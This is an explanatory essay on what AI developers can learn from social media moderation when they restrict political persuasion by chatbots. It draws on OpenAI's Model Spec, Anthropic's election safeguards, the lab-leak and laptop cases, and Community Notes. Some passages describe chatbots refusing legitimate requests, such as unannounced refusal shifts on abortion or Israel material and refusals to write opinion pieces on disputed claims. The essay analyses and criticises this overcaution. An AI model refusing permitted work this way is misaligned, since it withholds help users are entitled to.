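# What AI developers can learn from social media content moderation when they limit persuasion by their models

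## How platforms restrict posts and how developers restrict persuasion by models

Content moderation is how a social media company decides which of its users' posts to remove, label, show to fewer people or leave up. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) built large moderation operations during the 2010s and drew complaints over almost every choice. Some critics faulted them for leaving up misinformation (false or misleading claims, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive). Others accused them of favouring one political side or of censoring posts on a government's behalf.

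Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make related choices about the text their own products generate. Many of these choices concern persuasion, which is communication meant to change what someone believes or does, by honest or dishonest means. A developer can let a model argue for a political position, have it lay out several positions, or train it to decline. Manipulation, which is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgment, is the easiest kind to object to, though people disagree about where it begins.

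In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts governments, not companies. It doesn't prevent Facebook from deleting a lawful post or OpenAI from training a model not to endorse candidates. The limits a company sets for itself are therefore mainly questions of policy and ethics rather than law. Legal questions arise when officials press a company to change its rules, as in *Murthy v. Missouri*, or when a court must decide whose speech a feed or a chatbot's answer is, as in *Moody v. NetChoice* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

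### The platform's tools

Suppose a city is about to vote on a ballot measure that would introduce rent control, a legal cap on rent increases. A tenants' group falsely posts that landlords evicted 10,000 families last year. The platform can delete the post, add a label with a correction, or have its ranking system show the post to fewer people. If the group keeps posting false figures, the platform can suspend its account. The platform can also decide to do nothing, and critics often attack that decision.

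The EU's Digital Services Act also defines moderation broadly. Under Article 3, it includes removing or demoting a post, stopping it from earning money, and closing the author's account.

Platforms moderate a post more or less strictly depending partly on how it reaches people. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes four layers: the posts themselves, their ranking, the platform's recommendations, and advertising. Moderators apply stricter standards where the company itself promotes the material and where the audience is larger. They also learned to rely on behaviour more than on words, because people misspelled slurs and hid text in images. A program for finding misinformation might barely use a post's content and instead track how fast and in what pattern accounts reshared it.

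### The developer's tools

A developer has no post to act on, so it works on the model and on the people who use it.

A model learns to write from a very large collection of text, which the developer can filter. In later training, the developer rewards some answers over others until the model tends to produce the preferred kind. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses this stage to teach political balance, as it explains in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It also tells Claude to be politically balanced in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation on its website.

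Filters are separate programs that check a user's request or the model's output. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, compared the published rules of 14 text and image generators and found that these tools typically block a flagged request and return a warning or an error. They also mention that ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before election day in 2024. The closest equivalent to a platform's label may be the banner Anthropic shows people who ask Claude about voting, which links to a nonpartisan source.

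The developer also has a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and can suspend customers who break it. Blocking access to a model is a counterpart to taking down a post. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, recalls that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, blocked downloads of a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from the far-right board 4chan. Some users called this censorship.

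Several developers publish a model specification, which describes how their models should behave. OpenAI has its *Model Spec*, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which plays a direct part in training (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). These documents are the best public evidence of how a developer wants its models to behave, but they are weaker evidence of how the models actually behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its document is partly a target and that its current models do not fully match it.

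### Four decisions about persuasion

People often talk about "political persuasion by AI" as one thing. The rent control measure shows at least four, and developers treat them differently.

Suppose a renter asks a model only what a rent cap on the ballot would change. The model could explain the cap and then add that it would protect families and that the renter should vote for it. OpenAI rules this out in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), under the heading "Don't have an agenda". OpenAI also considers it steering if a model leaves out one side's arguments or refuses to discuss a controversial subject. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic similarly instructs Claude in its system prompt to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric.

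Suppose the renter now asks whether the model thinks rent control is a good idea. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and the model may reply that it has no opinion but can set out several perspectives. On questions of fact, though, OpenAI wants the model to follow the evidence, and it warns against false neutrality where no serious opposing view exists. Rent control raises both kinds of question. The model can set out perspectives on whether a city should accept less construction in return for stable tenancies, since that depends on values. But if it also just says "it's complex" when asked whether earlier caps reduced construction, it has avoided a question it should answer from the evidence.

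This neutrality is only a default. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's model can instruct the model to take a side, and in OpenAI's example it then says without qualification that affirmative action is wrong. A landlords' association could presumably instruct it to oppose rent control, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such instructions. OpenAI holds ChatGPT itself to a stricter standard, promising never to use its own hidden instructions there to compromise objectivity.

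Next, the renter wants an opinion piece in favour of the measure for the local paper, and the model is supposed to argue for it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who requests a case for limiting buildings to three storeys, and it classes a refusal as a violation. This is a change from the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, whose defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By late 2025, a user who wrote that taxes are bad and asked for a rebuttal was supposed to get one.

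The permission does not cover political content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. OpenAI forbids such content, and neither users nor business customers can switch that rule off. The model may write an opinion piece for a whole city, but not a letter that plays on an elderly neighbour's fear of eviction. The rule also limits what honest users can get. In another of OpenAI's examples, a father of two describes himself and asks the model to talk him out of his choice of candidate. The model gives him relevant information and general arguments but no tailored persuasion, because otherwise anyone could obtain it by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

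Finally, the campaign for the measure wants 50,000 text messages tailored by age and neighbourhood. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit this for ballot measures as well as for candidates, even if the messages are accurate and a person reviews each one before it goes out. The campaign may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech or think up a slogan that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt, and it kept the ban in the October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The election rules that Anthropic describes focus more on deception. They forbid deceptive campaigns and false information about voting, but in its tests Anthropic counts requests to create campaign content as legitimate.

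### How the two situations differ

Platforms restrict posts that their users write, whereas developers restrict text that their own models generate. Removing the tenants' post limits the tenants' speech, but if ChatGPT tells a renter that the measure will make housing scarcer, the model itself has written that claim. Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, make the same distinction in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. They add that US platforms are generally free of liability for users' posts under Section 230, the law that shields online services from most claims over content supplied by others, and that legal experts largely expect no such protection for chatbots. However, Gao and colleagues found that the terms of 12 of the 14 tools they studied make users responsible for both what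 they enter and what the tool produces.

Each position is partly right, depending on the decision. An argument that nobody requested comes only from the developer's product. An opinion piece that a tenant requested, edited and signed is much closer to an ordinary post, and so are a campaign's text messages, so lessons from platforms should apply more easily to them.

The author of a removed post can also complain, but a user may not know that a model has left something out of its answer. The renter who gets a lukewarm case for rent control has no stronger draft to compare it with. Outsiders have to test models to find out what they withhold. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending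 on the model, but they changed without announcement. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing passages on medication abortion. Dai and colleagues suggest the Gaza war and a Texas bill as possible explanations but do not claim to have shown a link.

Their method detects when a model refuses to repeat a text, but it would miss a model that argues well against rent control and weakly for it. To find that difference, a tester has to make the same request for each side and compare the responses. Anthropic measures even-handedness this way, and a model would score badly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposite one.

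This contrast has exceptions, though. Platforms can demote a post without its author noticing, and open refusals by chatbots do produce complaints. Gao and colleagues collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools, many from frustrated users. Those users mostly have no official channel for their complaints. Only five of the 14 tools studied clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned restricted accounts rather than blocked answers.

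Most posts are public, but most chats are private. Landlords can see and answer a false eviction figure that a tenants' group publishes, but nobody else is there to object when a chatbot gives the same figure to one renter. Private chats also lack much of the evidence that platform moderators came to depend on, such as patterns of resharing. Forum AI notes that developers can still look for suspicious behaviour across accounts. Text produced in bulk is a partial exception, because a campaign has to send it somewhere, and a platform's moderators may see it there.

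Facebook's rules apply only on Facebook, and people who dislike them can post elsewhere. But one model may underlie thousands of apps, and a slant it acquires in training can turn up in all of them, including apps whose users have never heard of the developer. Gahntz observed in 2023 that app makers were starting to add their own safeguards, as Snapchat did for its My AI chatbot. So if a renter finds a chatbot slanted against rent control, the cause may be the developer's training, the app maker's instructions, or both, and the renter cannot easily tell which.

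### Arguments for and against the comparison

Gahntz, a policy researcher at Mozilla, made an early case for borrowing from social media. He called platform moderation "still awful", but thought AI developers could at least copy its better practices, such as regularly reporting how often they reject requests and why. In *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri likewise groups chatbots with search engines and social platforms as technologies through which people consume media.

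*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) gives the fullest comparison, going through generative AI and social media feature by feature. Both personalise what people see, moderate content, and make decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. They differ in that chatbot users converse with the chatbot itself, and its moderation happens out of sight, before anything reaches them. Appel concludes that, for the purposes of regulation, these are mostly differences of degree.

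That seems right for remedies such as audits and access for researchers, but less convincing for persuasion. A platform that does not want to judge the tenants' figure can leave the post up, and the words remain the tenants'. A model doesn't have that option, because when a user asks about the figure, it has to write an answer or decline, and the developer has shaped the response either way.

Carozza and Nossel worry that developers are repeating an old mistake by starting with thin rules. They compare Meta's roughly 80 pages of standards for social media posts with its chatbot's use policy of just over three pages, and say OpenAI's guidelines run to little more than 1,000 words. That count must leave out the *Model Spec*, which is many times longer. They are still right that a short ban on "disinformation" will be as hard to interpret for a chatbot as it was for Facebook.

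The former Meta employee who wrote for Forum AI accepts the parallel but draws a different lesson from it. In this writer's view, platforms wasted fifteen years on whether posts should stay up or come down, when they should have asked what kind of information environment they wanted. Chatbot developers can't avoid that question, because someone has to decide what a good answer looks like. Forum AI has an interest in the question because it evaluates models for neutrality. People who distrust corporate control of speech may also find the new question worse, since answering it requires the company to choose what an answer says as well as set its limits. Developers also still make yes-or-no rules, such as OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages.

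The plainest dissent comes from Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist who writes about child safety. In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, Hinduja (2026) argues that lawmakers built online safety rules around one person harming another through a platform, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no such person on the other end. He makes an exception for companion apps, which simulate a relationship. In persuasion, his objection applies to a renter alone with a chatbot that leans towards "no", a situation platform rules never had to cover. It doesn't apply to a campaign that orders 50,000 messages under invented names, because that is a case of people deceiving people, which platforms have long experience with.

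## The lab-leak and Hunter Biden laptop decisions: removing claims that could not yet be judged

Social media platforms have made some damaging mistakes in trying to limit deception. In two well-known cases, they restricted a claim while the facts were still in dispute, then reversed themselves. One was the claim that people had made the virus that causes COVID-19. The other was a New York Post story, published about three weeks before the 2020 presidential election, about emails from a laptop said to belong to Joe Biden's son Hunter.

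### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, Facebook deleted false claims about the virus only if they could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures it. Outside fact-checkers reviewed other doubtful posts, and Facebook labelled those they rated false and showed them to fewer people. Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, described this policy in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020).

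On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, Facebook widened the rule to remove more claims that it considered "debunked". It warned that it might also remove accounts and groups that kept sharing them. The added claims included that vaccines cause autism, that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured.

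The claim that the virus was man-made did not fit well with the others. Researchers had studied vaccines and autism for two decades, but nobody had established where the virus came from. Believing it was man-made also posed no obvious physical danger to the believer, unlike believing that bleach cures COVID-19.

People often call this a ban on the lab-leak theory, but Facebook's wording was narrower. The list did not mention the possibility that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory studying it. Moderators would have had to distinguish that idea from the claim that the virus was man-made, in posts that often mixed the two.

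Facebook lifted the ban on 26 May 2021, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. On the same day, President Biden ordered intelligence officials to redouble their inquiry into the origin, including a possible laboratory leak, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*. Nobody had shown during the three and a half months of the ban that the virus was man-made. But officials were now openly treating its origin as an unanswered question, which made it hard for Facebook to keep calling the man-made claim debunked.

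### Twitter, Facebook and the laptop

On 14 October 2020, the New York Post reported that Hunter Biden had introduced his father, then vice-president, to an adviser to Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company on whose board Hunter sat. The paper got the material through Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer. DW reported in *Twitter backs down in NY Post Hunter Biden row* that other news outlets could not confirm the story and that Joe Biden dismissed it as a smear.

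Twitter suspended the Post's account and stopped all users from sharing links to the story, even in private messages. For hours it didn't tell them why, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

Twitter blocked links to the Hunter Biden laptop story under a 2018 rule against distributing hacked material. Yoel Roth, who led its trust and safety division, described the decision to Congress in his *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD* (2023). Twitter had written the rule to stop hackers from using the site to spread stolen documents, as Russian military intelligence had done in 2016. The laptop story looked similar, but Twitter had only public reporting as evidence. Roth recommended that Twitter just stop its algorithms from promoting the articles. The rule did not provide for that step, and Twitter wanted to apply its policy consistently, so it blocked the links.

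It was doubtful whether the rule applied. According to a release from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee, a congressman at a later hearing read out a message in which Roth had written, on the morning of the decision, that the story was not clearly a violation. Roth replied that he did not specifically recall the message. Vijaya Gadde, who was Twitter's top lawyer at the time of the decision, testified that some of the material had looked as if it might come from hacking, as The Day reported in *Ex-Twitter officials admit mistake squelching Hunter Biden story*.

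About a day after the block, Gadde announced that Twitter would remove hacked material only if the hackers, or people working with them, shared it directly, and would label other posts instead of blocking links. She said the old rule could harm journalists and whistleblowers, according to MPR News' *Twitter changes hacked content rules after Biden story furor* (2020). Twitter still had not established that the emails were genuine.

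Facebook took a milder course, close to the one Roth had wanted for Twitter. It sent the story to fact-checkers and demoted it while waiting for their answer. The FBI had earlier warned the company about a possible Russian operation involving the Biden family and Burisma. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, later wrote in a letter to Congress (Meta, 2024) that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. He added that the company no longer demotes posts in the United States while it waits for fact-checkers. Meta has since ended its US fact-checking programme.

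According to a report from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee (2024), the FBI had authenticated the laptop nearly a year earlier but still led the companies to expect Russian disinformation. The committee considers this a deliberate campaign, but Roth told Congress that the officials he dealt with had acted with integrity. On either account, the people deciding what to do with the story did not know the most important fact, which was that the FBI had authenticated the laptop.

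### How uncertainty became a mistake

In both cases, the platforms acted on a claim before they could check it. Facebook's staff could not investigate a virus in Wuhan, and Twitter's staff could not inspect the hard drive. Facebook relied instead on health organisations for the virus and on an FBI warning for the laptop. Twitter relied heavily on its experience of 2016, and Roth says the company erred because it wanted to avoid repeating that year's failure.

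It is often sensible for platforms to rely on outside experts' judgement. The WHO, for example, knows far more about vaccines than Facebook does. But experts are more confident in some opinions than in others, and a removal rule doesn't account for this. Under such a rule, a moderator who thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true can only remove the post or leave it up. Demoting the post is a partial solution, although Facebook came to regret that too.

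When the expert view later shifts, or people notice that it was weaker than the rule implied, the company has to reverse its decision publicly. Facebook and Twitter did so because they lacked good grounds for removal, but many people probably took the reversals as an admission that the claims were true.

Facebook made this worse by listing the claim that the virus was man-made as "debunked" alongside the claim that vaccines cause autism. When it took the first claim off the list, users who already distrusted Facebook had a reason to doubt that the second had been debunked, even though the evidence on autism had not changed.

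FIRE (2024), a US free-speech organisation, argues that the laptop decision backfired because it gave critics a standard example of platform bias and prompted a Florida law against censoring news outlets. In its survey with Ipsos, 64% of Americans did not trust social media companies to decide fairly what to allow. This is consistent with FIRE's argument, but we cannot tell from one survey how much of the distrust came from the lab-leak and laptop reversals, and just as many respondents distrusted the government to make such decisions.

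### The case for removing claims early

Roth thinks Twitter got the laptop decision wrong, but his testimony includes a good argument for acting before the facts are known. A company that waits for proof of foreign interference may not get it until after the election. The US government did not declassify the details of Russia's 2016 hacking campaign until long after election day, and Congress and the public then blamed the platforms for doing too little.

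Delay can also be dangerous in a pandemic, because someone who reads that bleach is a cure may act on it that evening. The evidence against that claim was clear from the start, so Facebook was unlikely to have to reverse its decision to remove the claim.

Defenders of removal can fairly add that the claim of a man-made virus was one entry on a long list. Meta said in 2022 that it had removed 25 million pieces of COVID-19 content (Fortune, 2022). One bad entry does not make most of those removals wrong, but the total doesn't show that they did any good. Facebook's figures on labels don't show how well the labels worked either. Rosen reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a fact-check warning did not go on to view the original post. We can't tell how much of that was due to the warnings without knowing how often people open similar posts that have none.

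In *Robust Content Moderation* (2024), the economists Scott Duke Kominers and Jesse Shapiro use a mathematical model to study when moderation works even if people adapt to it. In the model, a sender transmits a signal, a moderator can block or alter it, and a receiver then decides what to do. They prove that the moderator can reliably change the outcome only by removing information that the receiver cannot recover.

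Bomb-making instructions contain information that people need to build a bomb, so a moderator who removes them from every available source prevents people from building one. A baseless claim that vaccines are dangerous contains no information about their safety, so removing it withholds none. People who trust those who make such claims more than they trust the platform can still act as if they had seen the claim.

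This test is demanding because it assumes that people will work around the moderator whenever they can. Many users would never search for a missing post. But the assumption fits the laptop case well. The story remained on the New York Post's website, and blocking it gave people a new reason to look for it.

### Did removals and suspensions reduce misinformation?

Research on Facebook and Twitter points in different directions.

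In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. About two-thirds of them opposed vaccination. The researchers used a year of posts from before Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to forecast what would have happened without the new rules. They then compared the forecasts with actual posts up to February 2022, and checked whether pro-vaccine pages and groups had changed in the same way.

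Facebook removed a lot of material. By the end, 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 28 of the 92 antivaccine groups were gone. The number of posts fell to about half the forecast on antivaccine pages and to about a third of the forecast in antivaccine groups.

Engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) did not clearly fall. On antivaccine pages it was 27% below the forecast, but the true change could have been anything from a 72% fall to a 90% rise. In antivaccine groups it was 33% above the forecast, although that rise was not statistically significant compared with the change in pro-vaccine groups. Posts alleging severe vaccine reactions became a larger share of what remained on the pages. Links to alternative platforms such as Rumble and Gab became about three times as common.

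Broniatowski and colleagues think Facebook's design helped people get around the removals. Pages linked to similar pages, groups posted copies of the same material, and users' reactions pushed posts up other people's feeds. Alternatively, interest in vaccines may have surged when the first COVID-19 vaccines became available in December 2020, and a forecast based on earlier posts could not reflect that increase. The pro-vaccine comparison only partly accounts for this because it included just eight groups.

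The more encouraging evidence comes from Twitter. In January 2021, after a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, Twitter banned Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the effects in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, using a panel of about 550,000 US users they had checked against voter records to make sure they were real people.

*Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024), a university press release about the paper, reports that people who followed the banned accounts had been sharing more links to known misinformation sites than the panel average, but shared fewer than average after the bans. The panel also included about 600 "super sharers", the top 0.1% of people who spread misinformation, and their number fell by more than half. The number of users sharing the QAnon conspiracy theory fell from about 650 to about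 200 within two weeks.

These are large changes, but the attack may have caused some of them by shocking people into posting less. Many of those who spread misinformation also left Twitter by choice, and they may have continued to spread it elsewhere.

*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used tweets about COVID-19 vaccines to study the same bans over a longer period. The community around Trump's account posted much less after the bans, but other right-wing communities posted more, and their tweets drew more retweets per follower. Overall, vaccine-sceptical communities' share of tweets rose from about 25% before Twitter's vaccine rules to about 60% by the end of 2022. The researchers describe these findings as associations and do not claim that the rules caused the increase. Other events, such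 as vaccine mandates, gave sceptics much to post about.

Both Twitter findings could be right. McCabe and colleagues counted links to misinformation sites soon after the bans, while Broniatowski's team followed a single subject for nearly two years. Bans may cut misinformation quickly and then lose their effect as other accounts replace the banned ones.

The bans could also have affected polarisation among Twitter users. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) tracked the news that 1,778 survey respondents shared on Twitter and compared these users with similar accounts on Reddit. The Twitter users' sharing became more ideologically extreme immediately after the bans, then moved back towards the centre over the following year. The Reddit accounts showed no such long-term shift. However, the sample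 was not nationally representative. Conservatives were also more likely to stop posting, which may explain part of the later move back towards the centre.

A company cannot learn from this research what to do with a claim that might be true. The studies mostly measured antivaccine material and links to sites with a record of falsehood. Even if suspensions worked perfectly against both, their success would not have justified blocking the laptop story.

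### YouTube's offer to banned creators

On 23 September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a Republican lawmaker that YouTube would let back creators it had banned for COVID-19 or election misinformation, Malay Mail reported in *YouTube lets banned creators back, ending Covid and US election blocks* (2025). YouTube had already retired its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024. One of the banned creators was Dan Bongino, who by then was deputy director of the FBI, according to CBS News. On 9 October YouTube opened a process for people with "lifetime" bans to try to return, focusing on those who had broken rules that no longer exist, Bloomberg Government reported in *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025).

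YouTube's offer to let banned creators return covers different cases. Some creators may have lost their channels over medical questions that were still open. Others had said that fraud decided the 2020 election, which was and remains false. YouTube invited both groups back because the rules had lapsed, so the invitation doesn't show which bans were mistakes. Republicans in Congress had also been pressing technology companies to undo such policies, so the offer is weak evidence that YouTube had changed its mind about the facts.

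### Disputed facts in a language model

YouTube's bans outlasted the COVID-19 rules behind them. A language model could have a similar problem. If a developer had trained a chatbot in February 2021 to treat every claim on Facebook's list as conclusively false, it would have told users that the virus was not man-made and refused to write an opinion piece arguing that it was. In May the developer could have deleted the line from its usage policy in an afternoon, but the model would have kept giving the old answer because training had already changed how it produced text.

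The developer could retrain the model, or correct it more quickly with a system prompt or a web search tool. But companies that build apps on the model might use neither. If the developer had released the model for download, people could also keep running the old version for years, some without knowing that it needed correcting.

Unlike a removal rule, a model can also express how certain a claim is. A good chatbot asked about the laptop on 14 October 2020 could have answered that the Post had published the emails, that no other outlet had confirmed them, and that the public had seen no proof of Russian involvement. The developer would not have had to retract that answer when better evidence appeared. Similarly, FIRE prefers labels to removal because they add context and let people draw their own conclusions.

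This works only if the model's confidence roughly matches the evidence. A model trained on many articles that call a theory "debunked" may dismiss it too firmly. A developer who fears that mistake may instead produce a model that hedges about everything and treats whether vaccines cause autism as an open question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns against this false neutrality.

A tester could check whether a model distinguishes unsettled claims from settled ones by giving it the evidence on the virus's origin that was available in February 2021, then the evidence available in May. The model's confidence should change on the origin but not on whether vaccines cause autism. Dai and colleagues count refusals, which would not show whether the model's confidence had changed in this way.

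Stating a degree of confidence is less useful when a user wants advocacy. Someone who asks for an opinion piece arguing that the virus escaped from a laboratory does not want it to end with an estimate that this is perhaps 40% likely. The developer then faces something closer to Facebook's choice, between helping and refusing, but with some options in between. The model can make the best case that the evidence supports, without inventing evidence such as a leaked document, and add a separate note on which points other people dispute, though the user can ignore it.

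Facebook's original rule on physical harm seems a better guide for refusals than its later list. A developer has strong grounds to refuse to write an advertisement for bleach as a cure. If it refuses to write the laboratory piece only because experts currently doubt the theory, it is relying on that doubt to last, as Facebook wrongly did.

Refusing would probably do little to stop the argument from spreading, either. By Kominers and Shapiro's logic, the user loses no information and can write the piece alone or try another model. The studies of bans offer little guidance here, since they measured how material moved among followers and groups, and a private chat has neither. A refusal does deny the user the model's labour. Someone who wants one opinion piece can easily replace that labour, but a campaign that wants thousands of different versions cannot, so a refusal is likely to matter more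 to the campaign.

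## Facebook's refusal to judge truth, and chatbots that decline to answer

When Facebook put the claim that the virus was man-made on its list of debunked claims, it was judging what is true, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long said it should avoid. In November 2016, days after Donald Trump's first election victory, critics accused Facebook of having helped him by spreading invented news stories. Zuckerberg replied that more than 99% of what people saw on the site was authentic, and that the company must be "extremely cautious about becoming arbiters of truth ourselves". His reason was partly practical, since some hoaxes are easy to disprove, but many more posts get the basic idea right and a detail wrong, or express an opinion that people report as false because they dislike it.

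In December 2016 Facebook began sending doubtful stories to outside fact-checkers to judge, at first ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes. The fact-checkers decided whether a claim was false, and Facebook decided what to do about it, usually labeling the story and ranking it lower. Both could then disclaim the result, because the fact-checkers could truthfully say that they had never suppressed a post, while Facebook could say that it left the judging to others.

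In September 2019 Nick Clegg, who then ran Facebook's global affairs, said the company would not send politicians' own statements to fact-checkers, even in paid ads, because it should not referee political debates. A few weeks later Elizabeth Warren, who was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, bought Facebook ads that announced Zuckerberg had endorsed Trump, then admitted this was untrue. More than 250 Facebook employees signed a letter opposing the exemption for ads. They pointed out that campaigns could aim an ad at a narrow group, which made it hard for anyone else to see a false claim and answer it.

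Zuckerberg restated his position in May 2020, after Twitter had added fact-checking links to two tweets in which Trump said that postal voting would lead to fraud. He told Fox News that Facebook shouldn't be "the arbiter of truth of everything that people say online". Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, replied that the links did not make Twitter an arbiter, because they showed people the conflicting statements and let them decide. By then, Facebook was already deleting false claims about COVID-19 that could cause physical harm. So the company did judge truth when it thought the stakes were high enough, and the dispute was about how high they had to be.

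### Meta's reasons for ending US fact-checking

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States and adopt Community Notes, X's system in which users write corrections and rate each other's. The US fact-checking programme closed that April.

Joel Kaplan, who had just succeeded Clegg, argued that fact-checkers have biases like everyone else and that these affect which claims they check and how they rate them. He wrote that the fact-checking programme, which was meant to inform people, had become a tool of censorship because it put warning labels on too much ordinary political argument and reduced its audience. Zuckerberg said more bluntly that the fact-checkers had destroyed more trust than they had created.

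Angie Drobnic Holan, who directed the fact-checkers' international network, replied that they had added information to posts and never removed a post. Meta had chosen the penalties itself, and could have kept the labels while dropping the demotions. Others doubted Meta's motive because the announcement came two weeks before Trump returned to office. Trump said "probably" when a reporter asked whether his past threats against Zuckerberg had led to the change.

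Kaplan also wrote that one or two in every ten of Meta's removals may have been mistakes. He was describing Meta's own enforcement, so his estimate doesn't measure how often fact-checkers were wrong. In a series of experiments, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that distrust of fact-checkers weakened their warnings but did not make them useless. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% on average, and by about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

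Kaplan's point about selection is stronger, because a fact-checker can rate every claim correctly and still favour one side by checking the other side more often. This kind of bias is hard to prove or disprove, because nobody has a list of all the claims that deserved a check.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter experiment called Birdwatch. A volunteer writes a short note on a misleading post, and other volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Simple voting would let the larger political camp decide which notes everyone sees, so Twitter's researchers looked for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022) published the method in *Birdwatch*, and Meta started with the same algorithm.

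The algorithm predicts how each rater will rate each note, on a scale where 0 is not helpful and 1 is helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean rating. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that in practice often resembles left and right. The predicted rating goes up if the two factors have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness left after the model accounts for generous raters and political sympathy.

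The algorithm receives only the ratings, not the raters' politics. It searches for the intercepts and factors that minimize the squared error in predicting those ratings plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on intercepts than on factors, so if shared politics can explain why people liked a note, the model attributes their ratings to the factors rather than to the note's intercept. In the published version, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

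Suppose the tenants' group posts its false figure of 10,000 evictions, and 100 people rate two notes on it. Ninety usually side with landlords (factor +1) and ten with tenants (factor −1). The first note says that the group always lies and that rent control ruins cities. The second links to court records showing 1,900 evictions. For simplicity, let μ be 0.2 and every rater intercept be 0, and ignore the penalty.

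| | Landlord-leaning raters | Tenant-leaning raters | Rated helpful overall | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note (factor 0.5) | 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 | 90% | 0.3 | No |
| Court-records note (factor 0) | 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.8 | 80% | 0.6 | Yes |

The partisan note is more popular, but the model attributes much of its popularity to the landlord-leaning raters. Both groups support the note with the court records, so the system publishes it.

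Meta therefore no longer needs to pick the fact-checkers, and anyone can inspect the published method. But the algorithm measures agreement rather than truth. A correct note that one camp refuses to accept will stay hidden, and this is most likely on the most divisive subjects. Meta also made a decision about what people should see when it chose agreement as the test.

### Effect, speed and coverage

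Notes seem to reduce sharing once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tracked about 40,000 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note, and compared those that received a public note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts were about 46% lower than they would otherwise have been. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

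Delay is thus a large part of the problem, and low coverage is the rest. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.7 million notes written on X up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. For the notes that did, the average wait fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025. In July 2025 X began allowing AI programs to write notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. This could produce notes faster, but it doesn't give the raters more time or make them agree.

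Meta's early results were similar. Guy Rosen reported in September 2025 that contributors had written about 15,000 notes since April and that Meta had published 6% of them. That is roughly 900 notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, submitted 65 notes over four months, and Meta published three. Meta does not demote posts that have notes. However, contributors can write notes on politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not rate.

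The volunteers who write notes also rely on the professional fact-checkers that Meta dropped. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Nadav Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that notes on X cited fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. If those organisations shrink because Meta stops paying them, the volunteers will have less to cite.

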